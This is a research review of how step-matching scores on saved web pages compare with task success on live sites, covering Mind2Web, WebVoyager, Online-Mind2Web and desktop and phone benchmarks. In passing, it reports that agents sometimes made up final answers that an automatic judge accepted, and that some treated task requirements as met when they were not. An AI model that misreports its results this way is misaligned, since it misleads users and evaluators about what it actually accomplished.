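Agent B scores higher than Agent A on both static measures but would be much worse to use. The lower bound holds for each agent but ranks them in the wrong order. This reversal depends on the difference in m. If A matched the demonstrator in more than 60% of its valid actions, its step score would exceed B's. Static comparisons are therefore more reliable between agents with similar values of m.

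Real agents can often recover, and this adds a third quantity. Let r be the probability that an agent notices an invalid action and gets back to where it was, free to try again. If x is its chance of eventually getting past a step, then x = q + (1 − q)rx, which gives

x = q / (1 − (1 − q)r)

If both agents recover equally well (r = 0.5), A completes 76% of the five-step tasks and B completes 24%. If B is very good at recovering (r = 0.9) and A cannot recover, B does better, completing 72% to A's 59%. A static test does not measure r. *UItron* gives the same reason for differences between its saved-page and interactive results, noting that agents can explore and correct themselves in an interactive environment, whereas any failed step on saved data fails the task.

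The formula assumes that the agent has unlimited attempts. A step limit makes recovery less useful, and *OpenCUA* argues that static and live scores should therefore agree better when the limit is low. With a limit of 15 steps, it found that live task success rose with static step success along a power law. The model also predicts a power law if there is no recovery and m is the same for all agents, because live success then equals (step score / m)^n. Accepting several answers per step, as *OpenCUA* does, probably also improves agreement, because it brings m closer to 1 for every agent.

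### Why training on the recordings raises the match rate

Agents differ in m partly because some have trained on the benchmark. Mind2Web's training data and all three of its test splits share the same pool of workers, recording tool and cleaning rules. A model fine-tuned on the training tasks can learn which of two links these workers tend to click, the order in which they fill in forms, and that a search task ends at the list of results. These habits carry over to unfamiliar sites and raise the step score there, whether or not they help the agent finish the task.

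Training should also raise q, since the workers' routes were mostly sensible, but the step score does not separate the two effects. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training agents for graphical interfaces, analyses a single page with three possible actions: the demonstrated one, a valid alternative and an invalid one. Suppose an agent chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and further training on demonstrations changes these to 70%, 0% and 30%. Its step score rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but its share of valid actions falls from 90% to 70%. According to the paper, this kind of overfitting also reduces the variety of an agent's behaviour, which it needs to recover from errors.

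A general-purpose model has to guess the benchmark's conventions. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often rejected every candidate element, claiming that the task could not be finished on the current page. They called this "somewhat accurate" because most tasks do take several pages, but it was scored as an error. Zheng et al. and Pan et al. each report fine-tuned models that outperformed general-purpose models on saved pages but did worse than them on live sites.

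### The same problem in imitation learning

Researchers who train machines to copy an expert encountered this problem before web agents existed. A learner that imitates a driver, for example, trains on situations the driver got into, but once in control, its own actions lead it into different ones. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that these errors compound, and that the bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert grows with the square of the task's length.

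Ross and colleagues restate the result precisely. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert in situations the expert reaches, and let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1. Over n steps, the learner's expected total penalty is at most n²ε higher than the expert's. The bound grows with n² because the learner can err at any of the n steps, and one error can spoil all the steps that follow. If ε is 1% and a task has 20 steps, the learner would make 0.2 errors per task on average when tested on the expert's situations, but when it acts on its own, its expected penalty could exceed the expert's by as much as 4. Some problems show this quadratic growth, so no slower-growing bound can hold in general.

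The theorem gives a worst-case bound, which is useful only for models that fail few steps. Flan-T5 XL failed 48% of steps in tasks that average 7.3 steps, so its bound is about 26 failed steps, more than the average task contains.

If the expert could take over after any wrong action and recover with an added shortfall of at most u, the total shortfall is at most unε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. Many websites allow this kind of recovery, since a user can go back or retype a field. However, ε in this version of the theorem is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, which a benchmark made of the expert's pages does not measure.

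Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger. The learner acts, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation the learner reached. DAgger adds these answers to the training data and repeats the process. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

### The same problem in self-driving cars

Developers of self-driving systems also use both kinds of test. They can measure how closely a model's steering matches recorded driving, or let the model drive. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to predict steering angles from camera images and compared the two measures. The models drove only in the CARLA simulator, not on real roads.

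The researchers calculated each model's average squared steering error on recorded drives and the share of 25 simulator trips it completed. For the half of the models with the lowest steering error, in a town that none had seen in training, the correlation between error and success had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

Two of the models had similar average errors but very different results. One crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. The crashing model made a large but brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average.

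The original squared error had a correlation of 0.39 with success. A score that only checked whether the model steered left, right or straight on had a correlation of 0.65. When the researchers added images from two cameras angled to the sides, so that the test included views like those from a car slightly off course, the correlation for squared error rose to 0.77.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison with 82 models, longer routes and heavier demands, including penalties for collisions and running red lights. The left-right-straight score had a correlation of only 0.22 with driving quality. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. They also tested small robot vehicles in the real world and found broadly similar trends. Their explanation includes a case similar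 to the wrong truck, in which merging into the left lane and merging into the right may be equally far from what the human driver did, but only one may hit another car.

Errors probably compound faster in driving than in web navigation, because a driver cannot undo a mistake the way a web agent often can with the back button. Steering error is also a matter of degree, while a web agent's click either matches the reference or does not. Still, the effect of the side cameras suggests that static web benchmarks could be improved by saving some pages that follow a wrong click, along with what a competent person does next.

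## Experiments that test the same agents both ways

Several research groups have run the same agents on saved pages and on sites that respond to actions. An ideal comparison would also use the same tasks and run both tests in the same week, but none of the experiments below does both. Websites change between the recording and the live run, and some researchers used different tasks for the two tests.

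### Ninety tasks on saved pages and live sites

Zheng and colleagues compared four agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks from the three test splits. A Flan-T5 XL fine-tuned on Mind2Web and a text-only GPT-4 given a few examples both use MindAct's method of shortlisting elements and then choosing one. The other two agents are versions of SeeAct, the researchers' own GPT-4V agent, which describes each action in words before finding the element. GPT-4V picks the element from a list in the ordinary version, while a person picks it based on the description in the other, which shows how well the model plans when grounding is nearly perfect.

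The person who watched each live run also decided whether the agent had completed the task. When a site no longer supported a task, the researchers substituted another task from the same split. The table gives the number of tasks out of 90, with percentages in brackets.

| Agent | Every step matched, saved pages | At most one step wrong, saved pages | Completed live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL, fine-tuned | 4 (4.4%) | 22 (24.4%) | 8 (8.9%) |
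| GPT-4 | 1 (1.1%) | 11 (12.2%) | 12 (13.3%) |
| SeeAct with GPT-4V | 3 (3.3%) | 11 (12.2%) | 34 (37.8%) |
| SeeAct, person picks the element | 12 (13.3%) | 25 (27.8%) | 46 (51.1%) |

The clearest reversal is between Flan-T5 XL and the ordinary SeeAct. On saved pages, Flan-T5 XL did better by every measure. Its step success over the full test splits averaged 44.5%, against 36.5% for SeeAct, and it passed twice as many tasks when one error was allowed. On 90 live tasks, SeeAct completed 34 and Flan-T5 XL completed 8, a gap far too large to be chance.

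The reversal between Flan-T5 XL and GPT-4 is much less certain. Although GPT-4 had the lower step success rate, about 30%, it completed 12 of the 90 live tasks and Flan-T5 XL completed 8. Zheng and colleagues count this as further evidence for large general-purpose models. But the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's lead on live tasks runs from about −5 to +14 percentage points, so the two agents may be equally good at them.

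Static and live evaluation both ranked SeeAct above GPT-4, but the gap was smaller in the static scores. On the tasks that both attempted, SeeAct matched about 38% of steps and GPT-4 about 30%. On live sites, SeeAct completed nearly three times as many tasks as GPT-4.

The lenient static score, which forgives one error, still predicted live success poorly. It was nearly three times the live success rate for Flan-T5 XL and a third of it for SeeAct.

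Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tasks that can be completed in several ways, only one of which is recorded. Recovery from mistakes probably contributed too. They describe GPT-4V noticing that it had entered a phone number in the wrong format and deciding to correct it. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because both raise success on live sites and neither helps on saved pages.

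The researchers grouped the tasks by how many actions the demonstrator took: 37 tasks needed one to four, 35 needed five to nine, and 18 needed ten or more. All four agents succeeded less often on live websites in each longer group, and the gap between the two versions of SeeAct widened. Choosing the wrong element early spoils the later steps, so an agent with weak grounding loses more on longer tasks.

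### Forty tasks, a year after the recordings

Pan and colleagues found a similar reversal with a smaller sample. They drew 40 tasks from the test portion of Mind2Web-Live, their revision of Mind2Web for live sites. They marked "key nodes" in each task, points that any successful route must pass through, instead of asking a person to judge the whole run. The completion rate is the share of key nodes the agent reaches, and a task succeeds if the agent reaches all of them.

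| Agent | Step success, saved pages | Tasks with every step matched | Completion rate, live | Tasks completed live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, fine-tuned | 44.3% | 4 of 40 | 25.5% | 3 of 40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 1 of 40 | 35.4% | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 2 of 40 | 41.1% | 4 of 40 |

MindAct ranks first in the static test and last in the live one. Pan and colleagues describe the live ranking as the reverse of the static one, although GPT-4 stays ahead of GPT-3.5 in both.

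Live task success can't support this conclusion, since the three agents differ by only one task. If one missed key node is allowed, MindAct completes 5 tasks, GPT-3.5 completes 7 and GPT-4 completes 10, which points the same way but is still a small sample. The reversal therefore rests on the completion rate, where GPT-3.5 leads MindAct by 10 points and GPT-4 leads it by 16. When the researchers ran six models three times each on the full set of 104 test tasks, the standard deviation of the completion rate was at most 3.6 points. The gaps are larger than that, but repeat runs don't show how much the results depend on which 40 tasks the researchers drew.

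Three other differences between the tests could have produced some of the reversal:

- **Age.** MindAct learned from pages recorded in 2023, and the live test took place in 2024. Some sites had changed by then, and a model that had learned the old layouts would suffer more than one that had learned none.
- **Scoring.** Step success penalises unusual routes and the completion rate does not. An agent that often takes its own route would gain from the new scoring even if the pages stayed the same.
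- **Reproduction.** The researchers rebuilt MindAct's setting for the live test as best they could. Any flaw in the copy would lower its live score.

The first of these also matters in practice, because anyone who deploys an agent trained on recordings will be using it on sites that have changed since. But it keeps the experiment from isolating the effect of the testing method, and the reversal might have been smaller if the same agents had been tested both ways on the same day.

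The two experiments are also not fully independent, because both compare MindAct, using a Flan-T5 model fine-tuned on Mind2Web, with OpenAI's general-purpose models of 2023 and early 2024. Together they are good evidence that tests on saved pages overestimated this kind of fine-tuned agent. They provide little evidence about comparisons between two general-purpose models or between two fine-tuned ones.

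### How much the lower bound is worth

In principle, an agent's live success rate should be at least as high as the share of tasks in which it matches every step, provided that the site has not changed and the agent stops when it is done. Live success was higher in six of the seven comparisons across the two experiments. The exception was MindAct in the experiment by Pan and colleagues, where it matched every step in four tasks but completed three live.

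The exception is only one task out of 40, but it is informative because both tests used the same tasks. At least one of the four tasks that MindAct matched perfectly on saved pages must have failed on the live site. The most likely reason is the year between the recording and the test, although the reproduction or a failure to stop could also explain it. The claim that static task success is a lower bound should therefore be stated with its conditions, most importantly that the site has not changed since the recording.

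*UItron* tested models on popular Chinese phone apps and found, as is usual in such comparisons, that every model did better when it could act freely than on saved screens.

A lower bound can be correct but so far below the live result that it is nearly useless, as it was for two other agents. For the ordinary SeeAct, the bound was 3 tasks and the live result was 34. For GPT-4, the bound was 1 and the live result was 12.

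In *STEWARD*, Tang and Shin (2024) describe a browser agent built from off-the-shelf OpenAI models. On saved Mind2Web pages, it chose the recorded element and action at 47% to 49% of steps, depending on the split. Tasks in their main sample averaged about five actions, so if errors were independent, the agent would match every step in about 2% of tasks. They then ran it on live sites with 30 Mind2Web tasks, after updating the dates and other details, and checked each action by hand. It completed 12 tasks (40%). With only 30 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, but that is still far above 2%.

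Part of the reason is that Steward, to save money, discards most of a page's elements before the language model sees them. At about two steps in five, the discarded elements included the recorded one, so Steward could not have matched the demonstrator. It still finished 12 tasks, so it must often have found another way forward. Tang and Shin report that it frequently got no credit for choosing a sensible element, or one just above or below the recorded one in the page's tree. The filter also caused six of Steward's 18 live task failures.

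The extreme case is ScribeAgent, which Shen, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *SCRIBEAGENT*, trained on recordings of people's real work in the browser, mostly in business software, shops and social media. They tested versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on Mind2Web without training them on its data. On the cross-task split, neither version matched every step of any task, so the lower bound was zero. The researchers then combined each version with GPT-4o, which filled in details of the task, helped to choose between candidate actions and decided when to stop. These systems completed 51.3% and 53.0% of the 812 tasks in the WebArena sandbox, compared with 34.2% when GPT-4o played every role, so ScribeAgent contributed substantially. WebArena has different tasks and far fewer sites, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but nobody would have expected from the Mind2Web result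 alone that the agent would be useful.

### Changing the scoring rules instead of the test

Live testing is slow, so it is worth asking whether a better matching rule on saved pages could replace it. Shen and colleagues examined ScribeAgent's errors on Mind2Web and found three kinds that seemed unfair to penalize. The agent chose a smaller element inside the recorded one, or a different element with the same function, such as a page number instead of the "next page" button. It also clicked on a text box before typing, as people do, while Mind2Web expects the typing straight away.

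They changed the rules to allow for each of these. An element inside the recorded one now counts as correct, and so does any element with the same type and text. A click on a text box counts as the start of typing. The table shows the effect on the larger version of ScribeAgent when it picks an element directly from the whole page.

| Test split | Step success, official rules | Step success, looser rules | Task success, official rules | Task success, looser rules |
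|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | 35.6% | 52.0% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Cross-website | 32.5% | 59.8% | 0% | 11.8% |
| Cross-domain | 37.3% | 52.9% | 0% | 10.8% |

Shen and colleagues summarise the change as an average rise of 8% in task success and element accuracy. Their detailed results fit that figure only for task success in this direct setting, where it rose by an average of just under 8 points over both versions and all three splits. Element accuracy rose by 20 to 33 points.

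The size of the effect also depends on how the agent chooses an element. In a second setting, where ScribeAgent's answer passed through Mind2Web's own shortlist of elements, no score rose by more than 0.6 points. The shortlist replaces a small element with the larger one that contains it, so it had already corrected most of these cases.

Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the apparent failed steps in the direct setting came from how the steps were scored. The looser scores aren't the true ones either, because they can overstate accuracy. A rule that accepts any element with the same type and text would accept the wrong "Select Truck" button in a list of trucks, since the buttons differ only in the truck beside them. The rule would therefore miss the most important error in tasks that depend on picking the right item. Shen and colleagues also rescored only their own agent, ScribeAgent, so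 the new figures can't be used to compare it with its rivals. Looser matching still gives no credit for taking a different route, which is why they also tested in WebArena.

### Where the two kinds of score agree

The same paper has evidence in favour of static tests. Before settling on a final version, Shen and colleagues trained several small models on different amounts of data. They tested each on saved pages from their own recordings, counting exact matches with the recorded element, and then on 158 WebArena tasks. A Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters matched 29.3%, 32.7% and 35.0% of elements after training on one, three and six billion tokens, and its WebArena success rate rose from 44.3% to 47.5% and 55.0%. A Mistral model of the same size, trained on one billion tokens, scored lowest on both tests, with 19.9% and 41.8%.

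The saved pages and the sandbox ranked the models in the same order, which is what a developer choosing between versions needs, but the gaps differed in size. Mistral was more than nine points behind the comparable Qwen2 model on saved pages and only four tasks behind it in the sandbox. Static scores should rank agents correctly when the agents have similar habits, and these models probably did, because they learned from the same recordings and worked with the same GPT-4o helper.

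*OpenCUA* makes a broader claim, reporting a power-law correlation between scores on its static test, AgentNetBench, and success on OSWorld-Verified when agents have at most 15 steps. AgentNetBench consists of 100 recorded desktop tasks on Windows and macOS, with several accepted actions per step, and the agent must also stop at exactly the right moment. OSWorld-Verified is a sandbox of about 360 desktop tasks on Ubuntu. The paper's tables give both scores for five models, in per cent.

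| Model | Step success, AgentNetBench | Stops at the right step | Tasks completed within 15 steps, OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8 | 41.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0 | 50.5 | 4.4 |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1 | 80.0 | 26.0 |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2 | 44.3 | 24.3 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1 | 55.7 | 29.7 |

The agents rank in nearly the same order in both tests. Only OpenAI's agent and OpenCUA-7B swap places, and their sandbox scores are within the range of OpenCUA-7B's repeat runs (23.1% to 26.2%).

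However, the models fall into two groups, and most of the correlation comes from the gap between them. The Qwen2.5 models are general-purpose and complete almost none of the sandbox tasks, while the other three are specialised agents that complete about a quarter to a third. OpenAI's agent scores six points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on step success and completes six times as many sandbox tasks. OpenCUA-32B scores another six points higher on step success but completes only about a seventh more tasks than OpenAI's agent. A single power law fitted to all five models would predict about 15% sandbox success for OpenAI's agent, which achieved 26%, and about 42% for OpenCUA-32B, which achieved 30%. AgentNetBench can distinguish capable agents from incapable ones, but these results don't show that it can rank capable agents.

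The column on stopping may explain why OpenAI's agent does better in the sandbox than its average suggests. It stopped at the right step 80% of the time, compared with 44% for OpenCUA-7B. Stopping is a small share of all actions, so it hardly affects the average, but every task requires it once. The paper notes a different bias in favor of the OpenCUA models on AgentNetBench, because they trained on similar recordings with the same set of actions. When the step limit rises to 100, OpenAI's agent reaches 31.4% and OpenCUA-7B reaches 26.6%. This fits the paper's argument that static scores predict best when agents have little room to recover.

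The correlation therefore supports static tests that accept several answers per step and require the agent to stop deliberately, and Mind2Web does neither. The correlation is also indirect evidence about web agents on live sites, because it concerns desktop programs in a sandbox, with recordings from other operating systems.

Results from phone apps are weaker. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* compares six models on recorded steps and on AndroidWorld, a set of interactive phone tasks. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.66, below the roughly 0.89 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with only six models. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matched the fewest recorded steps (54.5%) but completed 52.0% of the interactive tasks, more than two models with higher step scores.

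### Newer models on Mind2Web's live successor

*GUI-Libra* has the most useful recent data on websites because it scores many agents on both saved and live pages. The saved pages come from a corrected version of Multimodal-Mind2Web, with the action history rewritten in ordinary language. The live test is Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is not strictly paired. Two AI judges, o4-mini and a smaller model called WebJudge-7B, scored the live runs, and the table gives the average of their verdicts.

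| Agent | Step success, saved pages (%) | Task success, live (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-8B | 50.5 | 28.0 |
| GUI-Libra-4B | 50.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.6 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5 | 47.0 | 29.7 |
| GUI-Libra-7B | 46.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 44.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.8 | 19.3 |
| GUI-Libra-3B | 42.7 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 41.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o | 36.2 | 24.3 |
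| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 23.4 | 4.8 |

The three GPT models each work with UGround, a separate model that finds the chosen element on the screen. The others use a single model for everything.

Across the 13 agents, the correlation between the two columns is 0.73, but it falls to 0.43 without Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is very poor at both tests. In the desktop results, too, a static score identified the agents that could hardly do anything but was much less reliable among the rest.

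Some pairs of agents still rank differently on the two kinds of test. GPT-4o matched 36.2% of steps and Qwen2.5-VL-32B matched 44.9%, yet both judges found that GPT-4o completed far more live tasks. By o4-mini's count, GPT-4o completed about 56 tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-32B about 22, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain. In 2024, a general-purpose GPT model also did better live than its step score suggested. Here the other agent is a general-purpose model too, so fine-tuning on Mind2Web is not the only thing that can make static scores misleading.

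*GUI-Libra* offers a theorem about when the step score should predict live success. Let J be the agent's chance of completing a task, H the maximum number of steps, and M its step score. Let η be the probability that the agent takes a valid action that differs from the recorded one, averaged over the recorded pages. Finally, let C measure how much more often the agent reaches a given page than the demonstrators did, with 1 meaning no difference. Then, if every failure involves at least one invalid action and the agent never reaches a page outside the recordings,

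J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The expression in brackets is the agent's rate of invalid actions on the recorded pages. Over H steps, the chance of at least one invalid action is at most H times that rate, and C adjusts for the agent spending its time on different pages from the demonstrators.

At current scores, the guaranteed minimum is usually zero or lower. For seven steps and C at its minimum of 1, it is above zero only if M + η exceeds 86%. GUI-Libra-8B has an M of 50.5%, so η, the share of its actions that are valid but unrecorded, would have to be at least 35%. The theorem is more useful for comparing agents. If C and η are about the same for two agents, the one with the higher step score has the higher guaranteed minimum. If C or η differs, the step score can be misleading. The GPT models may have a higher η than the Qwen models, although the paper did not measure it.

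The paper's own training results are more encouraging for static scores. The four GUI-Libra models are Qwen models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, and Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B) trained further on recorded steps, some of them from Mind2Web. All four improved on both saved pages and live sites, and the 3B model's live success rose from 4.8% to 21.3%. Training on recordings can evidently improve live performance too, although the 2024 experiments might suggest otherwise. *GUI-Libra* credits a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point during the last stage of training, which should limit changes in both C and η. However, a larger gain on saved pages did not always come with a larger gain on live sites. The 4B model gained more than the 8B model on saved pages (8.8 points against 6.7) but less than half as much on live sites (4.0 against 8.7).

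Other recent work pairs static scores with sandbox tests. *Why Generate a Click?* tests its method on Mind2Web steps and then on 174 WebArena tasks and all 119 MiniWoB++ tasks, resetting the WebArena sites before every run. This design avoids most of the confounds in the 2024 experiments, but it leaves out the live web.

None of these experiments includes an agent trained or scored on WebLINX, so they don't show how well its turn score predicts an agent's usefulness to a real user. A live version of WebLINX would be harder to arrange, because someone would have to play the instructor and respond to whatever the agent did.

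## What tests on live websites have found

Many tasks in WebVoyager, the most widely used live benchmark of 2024 and early 2025, did not require the agent to find its way around a website. Researchers usually treat results on live sites as a better guide to an agent's usefulness than results on saved pages, but this is reasonable only if the live tasks require that kind of navigation.

### WebVoyager

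*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent and a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking, ESPN, GitHub and Google Flights, with at least 40 tasks per site. One task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 on Amazon.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the tasks. The researchers rewrote some Mind2Web tasks for five of the sites and gave them to the model as examples. It produced about 100 more, which the researchers corrected by hand and added to the examples used to generate the rest. They then checked that few tasks repeated each other and that the sites contained the answers. Only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed list of correct answers. The others are open-ended, have too many valid answers to list, or depend on changing information such as flight prices.

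Human reviewers found that the WebVoyager agent, which uses screenshots, completed 59.1% of the tasks within its limit of 15 steps. A text-only version completed 40.1%. The gap was widest on sites with calendars and similar controls. On Booking, the agent completed 43.2% of tasks with screenshots and 2.3% without them. On GitHub, where most of the content is text, the two versions were about equal.

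In a sample of 300 tasks, the most common cause of failure (44.4% of failures) was getting stuck until the steps ran out, a failure that tests on saved pages cannot show. Some agents repeatedly scrolled the wrong part of a page or kept browsing irrelevant search results without changing the query.

Another result in the WebVoyager paper suggests that its tasks were easy. He et al. ran the WebVoyager agent on 50 tasks from the live evaluation of SeeAct, an agent developed by Zheng et al. The WebVoyager agent completed 30% of them, about half its rate on WebVoyager's own tasks, and SeeAct completed 26%.

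By early 2025, developers were reporting WebVoyager scores near 90%. Zunic reported 89.1% for the open-source agent Browser Use in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*. Steel.dev's list of published scores, *WebVoyager*, gives 87% for OpenAI's Operator and 87.0% for the agent Kura. These developers did not all use the same tasks. Browser Use was tested on 586 of the 643, and Kura's developer removed 41 that it considered invalid or that needed a login. If the missing tasks counted as failures, both agents would score about 81%. Leaving out impossible tasks is fair, but each developer chose which tasks to leave out.

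### An agent that only searches

Researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how much navigation the WebVoyager tasks needed. Their paper, *An Illusion of Progress?*, describes a simple agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and checks whether the answer is there, without doing anything else on the site. The researchers judged the results by hand and found that the agent completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks spread across the sites.

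With a sample of 100, the rate for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from about 41% to 61%. Even 41% is surprisingly close to the 59.1% scored by a full agent that can click, type and scroll.

In an earlier test that seems to conflict with this result, OpenAI's GPT-4 (All Tools), which also relied on a search engine, completed only 30.8% of WebVoyager tasks. He and colleagues concluded that agents need to interact with websites directly. They also noted that GPT-4 (All Tools) could not open some sites, including Apple and Amazon. The search-only agent could follow Google's links into the sites, which probably explains part of the difference.

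Live scoring gives credit for any route that works, which is its main advantage over matching a recorded path. This includes routes that bypass the website, such as finding the price of a protection plan through Google. The user still gets the price, but this success is weak evidence that the agent could fill in a form or set a filter when no search result contains the answer.

A second weakness of the high scores is that WebVoyager's automatic judge relies partly on the agent's own final answer, and it often accepted answers that the agent had made up. Browser Use's 89.1% score came from this judge.

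### How Online-Mind2Web differs

The same researchers built Online-Mind2Web to avoid these problems. They started with 650 Mind2Web tasks, 47% of which were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. They kept 167 of the 650, rewrote 24, added 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. The final 300 tasks cover 136 websites, about two per site, so an agent tuned to a few sites gains little.

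They excluded ambiguous tasks and sites with strong defences against automated visitors. Deng and colleagues made a similar choice when they recorded Mind2Web, so both tests leave out an obstacle that users' agents will meet.

Each task starts on a specified website, and the prompt tells the agent not to use Google Search. The OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* requires all submissions to use the same starting point, because an agent that starts from Google might do the task on a different, easier site. This makes the scores isolate navigation ability better but makes the test slightly less realistic, since most users would let their agent search.

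The researchers grade difficulty by the number of steps a person needed. There are 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium ones (six to ten) and 74 hard ones (eleven or more). They also ran the search-only agent on 100 of the new tasks. It completed 22, with success rates of nearly 50% on easy tasks, 18% on medium ones and 3% on hard ones. The sample had a larger share of hard tasks than the full benchmark, and correcting for this raises the overall rate only to about 23%.

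### Six agents in 2025

At least two people judged every run from its actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed. Most of the figures by difficulty come from Steel.dev. Operator's figures for medium and hard tasks are calculated from the six-agent averages in the paper.

| Agent | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
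| Operator (OpenAI) | 61.3 | 83.1 | about 58 | about 43 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 (Anthropic) | 56.3 | 90.4 | 49.0 | 32.4 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 | 60.2 | 25.2 | 8.1 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 | 55.4 | 26.6 | 8.1 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 (Anthropic) | 29.0 | 56.6 | 20.3 | 14.9 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 6.8 |

Browser Use had reported 89.1% on WebVoyager but completed 30.0% of the tasks in this test. The tasks were different, agents could not use Google, and people rather than a model judged the runs, so the results don't show how much each change contributed to the lower score.

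*An Illusion of Progress?* stresses that three of the five newer agents did worse than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. The four lowest-scoring agents each completed between 84 and 92 tasks, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E all ran on GPT-4o, so the result suggests that different software around the same model made little difference.

The framework around the model made more difference in later runs. Researchers at Princeton University ran agents on the benchmark themselves, and GPT-5 scored 42.3% in the SeeAct framework and 32.0% in another on their *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard. The SeeAct score was the highest of their 22 results, all with models from 2025. The researchers have since paused updates to the leaderboard.

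The six agents ran under different conditions. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E were limited to 25 steps, and Claude Computer Use 3.7 to 50. Operator ran in OpenAI's own remote browser, often produced more than 100 screenshots, and took up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. When it succeeded, it used 2.6 times as many steps as the human annotator, while the other agents used about as many as the annotator. Part of Operator's lead may come from being able to explore more.

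Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. Compounding errors would produce this pattern. If easy, medium and hard tasks took 3, 8 and 14 steps, an agent with an 85% chance of getting each step right would complete 61%, 27% and 10% of them, close to SeeAct's results. An agent with a 94% chance would complete 83%, 61% and 42%, close to Operator's. The step counts are only illustrative, but they show how a modest advantage per step could become a fourfold advantage on hard tasks.

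### Where Operator went wrong

The researchers classified Operator's errors and found that 57.7% involved filtering and sorting, including setting the wrong filter or failing to set one. Another 19.6% were navigation errors. Operator often overlooked limits on numbers and dates or entered the wrong range, and it sometimes missed an unusual site feature that the task required.

Saved pages would hardly expose these errors, because the next snapshot shows the right filter in place whatever the agent did. If an agent looking for used cars under $20,000 sets the limit to $25,000, it loses credit for one step on a saved page, but on the live site every later action applies to the wrong list.

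Operator's strengths would also be hard to see in a static test. It rechecked the task's requirements and fixed filters that it had set wrongly or missed. It also used Ctrl+F to find text on long pages. Mind2Web would score a fix as a mismatch, because the recording contains no error to fix.

The weaker agents used keyword search too often, repeated actions that had no effect, stopped too early, or treated a requirement as met when it was not. For Browser Use, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator, failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups.

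### Scores in 2026

These results are out of date. The best agents now complete nearly every task in Online-Mind2Web, although the published scores come from several kinds of judge. The table draws on Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) and Steel.dev's list.

| System | Tasks completed | Who judged the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | Human reviewers, official leaderboard |
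| Navigator n1.5 (Yutori) | 97.3% | Human reviewers, official leaderboard |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | The company's own AI judge |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 92.8% | OpenAI, method undisclosed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 90.2% | Yutori, using the official guidelines |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84.1% | Browserbase, using its own automatic judge |
| Navigator n1 (Yutori) | 78.7% | Human reviewers, official leaderboard |
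| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (Google) | 69.0% | Human reviewers, official leaderboard |

Only scores from the official leaderboard are safe to compare, because changing the judge can change an agent's score by more than the gap between many of the systems in the table. Steel.dev lists Navigator n1 at 78.7% with human reviewers but 64.7% with WebJudge, the benchmark's automatic judge.

Careerflow, a company that supplies human reviewers, took over the official human evaluation for Online Mind2Web in 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web*). Developers run their own agents and submit the recordings. At least two reviewers judge each task independently, a quality check resolves disagreements, and a final review confirms the result. Careerflow describes itself as an unbiased third party with no stake in the outcome, but developers pay for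 the service, so it has an interest in their coming back.

The developer's own score and the outside reviewers' score are both public in only one case, Yutori's Navigator n1.5. Yutori measured 94.5%, and Careerflow and the benchmark's creators later arrived at 97.3%. Yutori now describes the benchmark as essentially "solved".

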